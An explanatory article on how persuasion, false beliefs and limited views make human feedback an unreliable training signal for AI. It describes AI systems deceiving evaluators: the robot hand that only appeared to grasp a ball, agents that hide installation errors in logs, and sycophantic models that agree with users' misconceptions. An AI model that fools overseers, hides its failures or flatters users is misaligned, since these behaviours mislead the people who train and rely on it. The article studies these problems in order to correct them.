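# How reliable human feedback is for training AI when evaluators can be persuaded or hold false beliefs

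## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. People rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then adjust the system to produce output that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, and is still part of how companies build such systems.

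This training makes a system better at producing answers that people approve of. Those answers are usually also correct or useful. But people sometimes approve of an answer because a fluent argument persuaded them or because they already believed something false, and nothing in the procedure itself distinguishes these approvals from well-founded ones.

RLHF suits tasks whose goal is hard to write down. Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its early uses were in control problems and games. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari video games using people's preferences between stretches of play. Helpfulness and tact are also hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to a panicking student, but most people can tell which of two replies they would rather get.

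### From comparisons to a score

A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert gives the example of a large model that had completed only this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a model that had also gone through RLHF and related training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

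The standard method for turning human approval into a training signal dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first show the model a set of well-written answers to imitate. But good answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as politeness or safety have no single correct version to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So developers have the model produce several answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer.

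Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second answer, which was correct. But the label records only the choice, so we can't tell from it whether the evaluator knew who the president was or liked the longer, more careful-sounding reply.

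Developers then train a *reward model* on many such choices. They commonly take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place a part that outputs a single number, the reward, for any question and answer. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

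$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the formula gives about a 77% chance that a person will pick Ramaphosa. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. A reward therefore has meaning only as a place in a ranking of answers, and that ranking comes from the people who compared them.

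Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, regardless of who the president actually is. If the evaluator picks Ramaphosa, the gap between the two rewards widens a little. If the evaluator picks Zuma, the gap narrows, and the adjustment is more than three times as strong because the reward model had assigned that choice a probability of only 23%.

### From the score to behaviour

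In the last step, the language model answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the evaluators, even on questions they never saw, so no person needs to read the answers.

A model that chases this score without restraint may drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

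$$\text{expected reward} - \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e<sup>r/τ</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the two answers about South Africa are the only ones available and the starting model gives them equally often, then with τ at 1 the trained model names Ramaphosa 77% of the time, as often as people would choose that answer. With τ at 0.2, it does so 99.8% of the time. In this way, an answer that most but far from all evaluators prefer can become nearly the only one the model gives. This is welcome when the majority is right, but the penalty only limits how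 far the model moves and does not correct for a mistaken majority.

Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the language model on the recorded comparisons themselves. This is simpler to engineer, but it relies on the same comparisons, including the mistakes in them.

### Who gives the feedback, and what they can check

An *evaluator* here is anyone whose judgement is used in the training or oversight of an AI system. Companies draw on several groups. In an undated document on privacy, OpenAI lists AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees, and users whose settings permit it. The most important distinction for judging whether an answer is right is between paid annotators, ordinary users and experts.

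Annotators are paid to compare answers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes hiring workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Annotators can see whether a reply follows the instructions, is rude, or contradicts itself, and they can check many simple facts with a short search. A long legal argument or a few hundred lines of code is harder to judge. Annotators also have to guess to some extent what would count as helpful, because they did not ask the question.

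Users know what they wanted, and sometimes they find out later whether the advice worked. But they usually click thumbs up straight after the reply, before they have tried the advice, and the ratings come only from users who choose to give them. Anthropic may include chats with explicit user feedback in its training data, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published for the model Claude Opus 5 under European rules.

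Experts can check substance, at least within their field. A structural engineer will spot a bad beam calculation that an annotator would pass, but is no better than the annotator at judging an answer about drug interactions. Expert time is also expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that companies typically collect human labels in advance, so as training continues, the labels increasingly describe an older version of the model.

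### What human feedback is still used for

RLHF is now one of several methods used in the later training of language models. Lambert divides this training into instruction tuning (the imitation of good answers), preference tuning (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution of a mathematics problem. Much of the recent growth in training has gone into such checkable tasks, where an evaluator's false beliefs can do little harm.

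Many tasks have no such check. Elasky and colleagues give creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as examples, and report that training in such areas still relies substantially on labels from human experts, ratings by AI models, or both. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet, are now used alongside simple preferences as a source of reward. *JudgmentBench* (May 2026) treats the two as the dominant forms of supervision where answers cannot be verified automatically. It also notes that little data exists for comparing them in expert fields, since few experts have judged the same work both ways.

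When an AI model does the rating, the process still depends on human judgement, but at a different stage. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. That work measured the judges by their agreement with people, so a judge could score well by sharing people's errors. The judges also had other faults, such as favouring longer answers and their own writing. Attempts to fix AI ratings often rely on human experts to write the rubrics or select the data.

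Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents confirm that people's judgements still enter the training of current models, but an outsider can't tell from them whether human approval supplies a large or small share of the reward. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its training texts, without separating human preferences from those of AI models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings, and that experienced professionals created data on real office work. It does not mention ratings or preferences. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* includes material from users, human trainers and researchers in general terms. In its description of training, OpenAI's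 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model learns through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but gives no breakdown of where the reward comes from.

### Persuasion, false belief and false approval

Suppose a homeowner wants to knock through the wall between her kitchen and dining room. She asks a chatbot whether the wall is load-bearing, meaning that it holds up the floor above. The chatbot wrongly tells her that it isn't.

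*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) adopts a similar definition from El-Sayed et al. and divides persuasion by its means. Rational persuasion appeals to reason and sound arguments. If the chatbot had told the homeowner to check which way the joists run and explained why that matters, it would have been persuading her rationally, and she might have discovered the truth.

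*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting weaknesses in reasoning. The chatbot manipulates the homeowner if it invents a building regulation, or if it assures her that any experienced builder could see at a glance that the wall is safe to remove. Manipulation does not require the chatbot to have an aim of its own, unlike *deliberate deception*, in which a model causes a false belief in an overseer to further an aim it pursues.

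Either way, the homeowner now holds a *false belief* that the wall carries nothing. If she then clicks thumbs up, she gives a *false approval*, which is an evaluator's acceptance of an output that is wrong or harmful. Only the approval enters the training data, and the belief and the approval don't always occur together. She might believe the chatbot but not click, or she might click because the reply was friendly, without having formed a view about the wall.

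Evaluators also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers, which is less harmful for training. Elasky and colleagues observe that it only withholds a reward the model had earned, whereas endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

A count of approvals says little about how well evaluators tell right from wrong. For that one needs *discrimination*, which is how much more often they approve right outputs than wrong ones:

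$$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose homeowners ask a chatbot questions about walls, and it gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. They approve 90 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, so discrimination, the gap between the two approval rates, is 30 percentage points. A new version of the chatbot writes more smoothly but is wrong just as often, and the homeowners now approve 95 right answers and 85 wrong ones. Overall approval has risen from 75% to 90%, which looks like progress on a company's dashboard, but discrimination has dropped to 10 points. If it fell to zero, approval would carry no information about whether an answer is right, and below zero, approval would favour wrong answers.

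Measuring discrimination requires knowing the correct answers, or *ground truth*. Experimenters can choose questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't. This is rarely possible in ordinary use, where people ask questions because they don't know the answers.

### Where the errors come from

The homeowner could have come to approve the wrong answer in several ways. Perhaps she already believed that a wall that sounds hollow when knocked can't be load-bearing. Many load-bearing walls are timber frames covered with plasterboard, and they sound hollow. In that case, the chatbot only had to agree with her, not persuade her, and she would have thought an honest answer was wrong. Errors of this kind come from beliefs the evaluator held before the model answered.

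Or she may have had no opinion until the chatbot cited its invented regulation, in which case the output created the belief. Unlike the first source of error, this one can grow as the model gets better at writing.

She may also have reasoned well from what she could see. The joists that would have settled the matter were above the ceiling, and nothing in the room or the reply showed where they were. If so, she lacked facts that opening up the ceiling would have given her, and training her to resist persuasion would not help.

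In practice, the sources of error in human approval overlap. An evaluator who cannot check an answer directly has more reason to rely on her existing beliefs and on what the chatbot tells her. Distinguishing these sources is still useful because they need different remedies and some are shared by more evaluators than others. If one annotator in ten clicks carelessly, the errors are scattered and the majority still favors the better answer. When most annotators hold the same false belief, their errors lean in the same direction, and adding similar annotators would only strengthen the reward model's preference for answers that fit the belief.

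Mistaken approvals do not by themselves make RLHF unreliable, and much useful training has been done despite them. Whether approval is a safe guide depends on how common the errors are, how widely evaluators share them, whether training pushes the model toward outputs that cause them, and whether anyone can notice them.

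## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on people's preferences. One task was for a robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp on the flat video that the evaluators watched, so they gave it positive feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the method, says the hand "only appeared to be grasping" the object.

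Evaluators in this kind of training had little information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and they spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, over about 70 hours of practice.

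The robot could have learned to put its hand there without any notion of a camera or an evaluator. It starts by moving at random, and some of those movements put the hand in front of the ball. If evaluators prefer clips of those movements, training makes them more frequent. Hovering is probably also easier to learn than grasping the ball.

More feedback of the same sort would not have helped with the robot hand, because the evaluators saw the new behaviour and liked it. Christiano and colleagues did find that training goes wrong when all the comparisons come from its early stages. In the video game Pong, for instance, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were very long. Comparisons gathered throughout training guard against this, because evaluators see the odd new behaviour and can mark it down.

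OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge, so evaluators could tell a hand on the ball from a hand in front of it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the hand had fooled evaluators, or for how well it grasped afterwards. The case shows that willing evaluators can be misled even on an easy task, but not how common this is.

### Believed success and true success

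An evaluator can only reward what she believes happened, so training on her approval makes the system better at producing results she believes are successful. Those results are actually successful only as long as her beliefs are accurate.

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the consequences. Suppose the robot can either actually try to grasp the ball or hover in front of the camera.

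| Behaviour | True success | Approval without depth cue | Approval with depth cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest grasping | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hovering | 0% | 90% | 20% |

Without the cue, hovering earns more approval than grasping, so training produces a robot that never picks anything up. Adding the cue gives grasping the higher approval rate, so training favours it even though evaluators are still fooled by one hover in five.

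Evaluators who can generally tell right from wrong can still reward the wrong behavior if they have a single blind spot that the system can find and exploit on every attempt. Suppose they watch 100 honest grasps and 100 hovering attempts without the cue, and approve exactly those honest grasps that succeed. They approve all 60 successes and 90 of the 140 failures, or 64%. Their discrimination is a respectable 36 percentage points, but training on their approval would still select hovering, because they approve 90 hovering attempts and only 60 honest grasps.

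The depth cue works in this example partly because the robot is already fairly good at grasping. Early in training, real attempts might succeed only 5% of the time. Hovering would then still earn more reward, since it wins approval 20% of the time even with the cue in place. A robot that settled into hovering might never practice grasping enough to make it the better strategy. When a task is harder to do properly, a lower rate of mistaken approval is enough to pull training away from it.

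### Random and systematic error

Evaluators also make plenty of mistakes that have nothing to do with what the robot did. They misclick, get bored or misremember which clip was which. Suppose that 20% of all labels flip at random, so that an approval becomes a rejection or the other way round. If a behaviour truly succeeds a fraction *s* of the time, and evaluators otherwise judge correctly, its approval rate becomes

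$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$$

A behaviour that succeeds 60% of the time then gets 56% approval, and one that succeeds 30% of the time gets 38%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so establishing it with the same confidence would take about three times as many labels. With enough labels, training still picks the right behaviour for any flip rate below one half.

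Christiano and colleagues allowed for evaluators' mistakes in their reward model. They assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, since people err at some constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. The model's predicted probability that an evaluator prefers a given clip therefore never exceeds 95%, and one absurd choice does not require a complete revision of what the model has learned.

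The results reported by Christiano and colleagues suggest that the main effect of ordinary human error was that training needed more labels. They compared real people with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the simulated robot tasks, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task, where people were asked to favour an upright robot and did significantly better. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often matched a set of program labels 40% smaller. Possible reasons they give for the shortfall include labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which labels came in. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were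 confusing.

The errors over the robot hand were systematic, meaning that they depended on what the robot was doing: evaluators wrongly approved of hovering but not of other failures. Allowing for random answers cannot correct this, because the allowance is the same for every clip. Collecting more labels cannot correct it either, and would only show more precisely that evaluators approve of hovering 90% of the time.

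### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The missing depth in the video is an example of partial observability, which means that the evaluator sees only part of what is happening. Another example in the 2017 experiments involved torques, the twisting forces in the robot's joints, which can't be seen on video. The standard versions of the robot tasks deduct points for large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. Similarly, people who rate ChatGPT's answers usually haven't seen the web pages it read, and the log of a software installation may leave out most of what the program did.

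Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a mathematical account of what RLHF does under this condition. A system's behaviour produces some full course of events *s*, with a true value G(*s*) to the evaluator. She sees only an observation of it, O(*s*), such as a video or a log, and quite different courses of events can look the same to her. From what she sees she forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each course of events *s′* that might lie behind it. She judges the observation by its expected value:

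$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

If a grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0, an evaluator who is 90% sure that a video shows a grasp gives it an expected value, G<sub>obs</sub>, of 0.9, whatever the hand actually did. She chooses between two videos by the Bradley-Terry rule, using these expected values in place of the true values, G. Standard RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything, so it learns G<sub>obs</sub> instead of G.

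Now take a *policy*, which is a system's way of choosing its actions. Call its average true value J and its average apparent value J<sub>obs</sub>. Training maximises J<sub>obs</sub>. The two can differ because the evaluator overestimates some courses of events (G<sub>obs</sub> is higher than G) and underestimates others. If we write Ē⁺ for a policy's average overestimation and Ē⁻ for its average underestimation, then

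$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy, which they take to be truly optimal. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy increases the evaluator's overestimation (Ē⁺) and looks better as a result (higher J<sub>obs</sub>). In *overjustification*, the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation (Ē⁻) but does worse at the real task (lower J). Hovering is deceptive inflation, and in the invented example it raises Ē⁺ from 0 to 0.9.

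Overjustification is less intuitive than deceptive inflation, since a better-informed evaluator sounds like a good thing. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explained both ideas with memories of household chores in a 2024 interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy whose parents tell him to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification. They correctly conclude that he is cleaning, but the detour slows him down and disturbs them while they are trying to watch television.

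Lang and colleagues also built two small examples around software installation, in which the evaluator sees only a log. In the first, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. A failed installation then leaves a silent log, which could also mean that the agent never tried. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will prefer the silent log to a visible error, so the agent learns to hide its errors, a case of deceptive inflation. In the second example, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If she is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print the report every time, which is overjustification.

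When Lang and colleagues ran these examples with a simulated evaluator, the agent's behaviour switched at the level of trust they had calculated, with four exceptions in the second example. This confirms their calculations but doesn't show how real people read logs.

In their main theorem, π\* is a policy that is optimal by true value but not by apparent value, and π<sub>obs</sub> is a policy that is optimal by apparent value but not by true value. Then π<sub>obs</sub> must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

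Going from π\* to π<sub>obs</sub>, J<sub>obs</sub> rises and J falls, so J<sub>obs</sub> − J grows. By the equation above, this can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, we have deceptive inflation, because J<sub>obs</sub> has also risen. If underestimation falls, we have overjustification, because J has also fallen.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The same events must always produce the same observation. The evaluator must choose by expected value, with a fixed amount of noise. RLHF must have unlimited comparisons and find an exactly optimal policy. No real training run meets all of these conditions. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator generous, and expect real people to do at least as badly. But assuming exact optimality can overstate the danger, because a robot that never happens upon the hovering trick won't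 be rewarded for it. I read the theorem as describing what training pushes a model towards and the two forms the damage can take. It gives no estimate of how likely or severe the damage is for a particular model.

Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptively inflating performance deliberately leaves out the agent's internal processes and covers behaviour learned by trial and error. A hand that learned to move into the camera's line of sight because evaluators rewarded it there therefore meets the definition, even though the deception was not deliberate.

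The damage also depends on the evaluator having outdated beliefs about the system. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. For her, apparent value equals true value on average. If she knew that this hand always hovers, she would reject even a convincing video of it. They reasonably call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator who knew that much would hardly need the video. But it suggests that telling evaluators about tricks a system has already learned might help, even if the video itself can't be improved.

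### Working back from what evaluators believed

Evaluators' mistakes would do less harm if developers knew what the mistakes were. If an evaluator approves a video of a hovering robot hand because she thinks it is grasping the ball, her approval is still good evidence that she values grasping. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a judgment of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw, and rewarding that behaviour when it actually occurs.

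One approach describes behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each feature has a true strength, a strength the evaluator believes it has, and a value to her. Her feedback is the sum of these values, each weighted by the feature's *believed* strength. If developers know the believed strengths, they can solve for the values from her feedback and then apply those values to the true strengths.

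Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator gives one valid piece of code a score of 1 and another, in which she has spotted a vulnerability, a score of −4. A vulnerability must then lower her score by 5. If she gives a third piece a score of 1 because she missed its vulnerability, developers who know about the oversight can correct that score to −4.

But this works only because she noticed a vulnerability once. Lang and Forré show that if the evaluator never detects any, her feedback is compatible with every value she might place on them, including positive ones, and a system trained on one of those could learn to write insecure code on purpose. The same limit appears in the 2024 paper's example of hidden error messages. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had used the hiding command, so feedback could not show how the evaluator would value the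 two cases separately. In four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, Lang and colleagues tried training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

To use this approach, developers need to know which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present, and how strongly she believes each to be present. Knowing of any restrictions on her values also helps. For the robot hand, a simulator can record whether the fingers are touching the ball. But a developer with that record could show it to the evaluators, or ask for their verdict after they learn how the attempt turned out, instead of modelling their beliefs. The method would be more useful where the true features are hard for anyone to establish, but in those cases developers have too little of the knowledge it requires.

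Lang and Forré suggest getting that knowledge from a large AI model. They prove that developers don't need the evaluator's exact features if they have a richer set that can express all of her possible values and the feedback that follows from them, and that leaves no ambiguity of its own. The internal representations of a very capable model might provide one. Developers could try to imitate the evaluator's beliefs by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version that might share her blind spots. However, a model can predict what a person will say without representing the world as that person does. Where the evaluator lacked information, such as the depth missing from the video, giving the model only what she saw might be enough. Lang and Forré tested none of this, and they describe the imitation of beliefs as the most speculative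 part.

Even with a perfect imitation, the values can be recovered in general only if evaluators at least sometimes recognise each kind of fault that can occur. The white lines of 2017 let evaluators do this without any model of their beliefs, because the developers could see what was missing from the picture.

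## Annotators who prefer agreement and confidence

The people who judged the robot hand could not see how far it was from the ball. Annotators who compare two chatbot answers can read both in full, but they may hold false beliefs about the subject or trust an answer because it sounds confident. Their choices can then reward wrong answers even before a model has learned to exploit these weaknesses.

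*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. Those models are now several generations old, but Sharma and colleagues also studied the human choices used to train such models. Crowd workers made these choices, though the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that ordinary users like flattery too.

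### Agreement in the preference data

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset that records which of two replies people found more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, friendlier, more concise or closer to the user's own beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the human choice from these comparisons:

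$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The weight α<sub>i</sub> is how much that feature affects annotators' choices. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that annotators preferred an answer by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone counted for more in some versions of the analysis. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so they did not simply prefer agreement to truth. But GPT-4 labelled which answers were truthful, so the analysis would have missed any falsehood that GPT-4 did not detect.

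Training can enlarge a six-point preference for agreement. If people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its reward 0.24 above the other's. A model that starts by giving both answers equally often, and trains with τ at 0.2, will end up agreeing about 77% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. To a first approximation, training increases agreement if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than its other answers. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop the increase.

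Annotators like other qualities besides agreement, so optimizing for their preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy, such as praising work because the user liked it, rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two forms of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

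### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

Sharma and colleagues then tested people and the reward model on 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user and was unusually persuasive, because the researchers had told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

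Five crowd workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They were not the users who held the misconception, and they were instructed not to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

The reward model behind Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare contradiction, such as "That seems wrong to me", in 95% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because a bare contradiction gives the user almost no information. Corrections with explanations usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

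Sharma and colleagues also drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and used the reward model to select one. For about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic. A perfect judge that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one would have selected a sycophantic answer for only 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a false answer above an available truthful one.

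The human results do not show whether the workers already believed the misconceptions or found the arguments convincing. Separating the two would require knowing the workers' beliefs in advance, as later work did with judges who held false beliefs about COVID-19. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that junk food has made human diets worse than they used to be. Sharma and colleagues warn that a few of the misconceptions they used may be true, so some choices counted as errors may not be errors.

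### Confident wording hides mistakes

An annotator with no opinion on a subject may still judge a response by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) began by examining how different errors affect overall quality scores. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

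For a second experiment they produced 1,500 texts, including product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, and secretly told the models to vary their tone. Some instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, others for a cautious and uncertain one. Crowd workers looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

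| Tone | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found about twice as many errors in assertive texts as in cautious ones, yet crowd workers reported fewer than a third as many. Based on the workers' reports, the assertive texts would have seemed the most accurate of the three types, when they were the least accurate.

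The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two texts, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes on both. A confident tone may influence evaluators less if they have time to look things up.

The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the researchers who supplied the comparison also expected tone to matter. Still, length alone doesn't easily explain why the gap between the two counts was widest for assertive texts and narrowest for cautious ones.

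Annotators also gave higher overall scores to texts that others rated as assertive (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues therefore suspected that RLHF would make models more assertive. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, did sound more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

### Reward models in 2026

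Three years later, reward models still favored agreement and confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four recent and one older, on questions with known answers. To measure agreement, they kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, added a user's right or wrong suggestion, and recorded how often the model favored the answer that agreed with it. The difference between the rates for right and wrong suggestions measures how well the model distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones.

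| Reward model | Agrees when user is right | Agrees when user is wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% | 72.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% | 58.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% | 40.9 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 60.2% | 63.3% | −3.1 |

The older model agreed with users slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The best recent model is far better, but in about a quarter of cases it still abandons a correct answer because a user suggested another.

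All five also penalised expressions of doubt. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it left out the words "I'm not entirely sure", and on average they picked correct answers 22.6% less often when those answers began with such a phrase. A model trained on these scores would learn to omit expressions of doubt even when they were justified.

Fein and colleagues partly corrected reward models' penalty on expressions of doubt. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it before the model computed its score. This method also reduced biases about length and the order of options. It did not work for agreement, because it made the reward models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right. Users are often right, and a reward model can distinguish agreement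 with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one only if it can identify the correct answer.

Attempts to fix one bias can also create another. Several recent reward models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, now sometimes rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this as a general hazard, in which correcting one bias redirects training towards others.

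These results concern models and don't establish how much of each bias came from annotators. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, argue that research on sycophancy neglects how people perceive it. The best recent evidence on the origin of sycophancy comes from Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, who measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had later training. That training includes imitating written answers as well as learning from preferences, so human choices are a likely cause but not the only possible one.

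### Why more raters do not cure a shared belief

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people as one remedy. Suppose five raters judge independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

If five raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time because most people hold the same false belief, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right about 15% of the time.

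A company that combines annotators' answers by majority vote might not notice that voting lowers accuracy on popular misconceptions. Imagine 100 questions, 80 of them ordinary ones that each rater gets right 80% of the time, and 20 on popular misconceptions that each rater gets right only 20% of the time. A single rater is right on 68% of all questions and a majority of five on 77%, so voting appears to work. But on the misconceptions, accuracy has fallen from 20% to 6%. A reward model trained on the majority's labels would learn these errors more firmly than one trained on the original votes, which include some correct answers. If the company then tests the reward model on labels from the same kind of annotator, it will count a repeated misconception as a correct prediction.

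Voting should still help with any misconception that most raters recognize as false. For other misconceptions, who the raters are matters more than how many there are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A majority can therefore depend heavily on who takes part, though the reversals don't show which verdict was correct.

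### Training the raters

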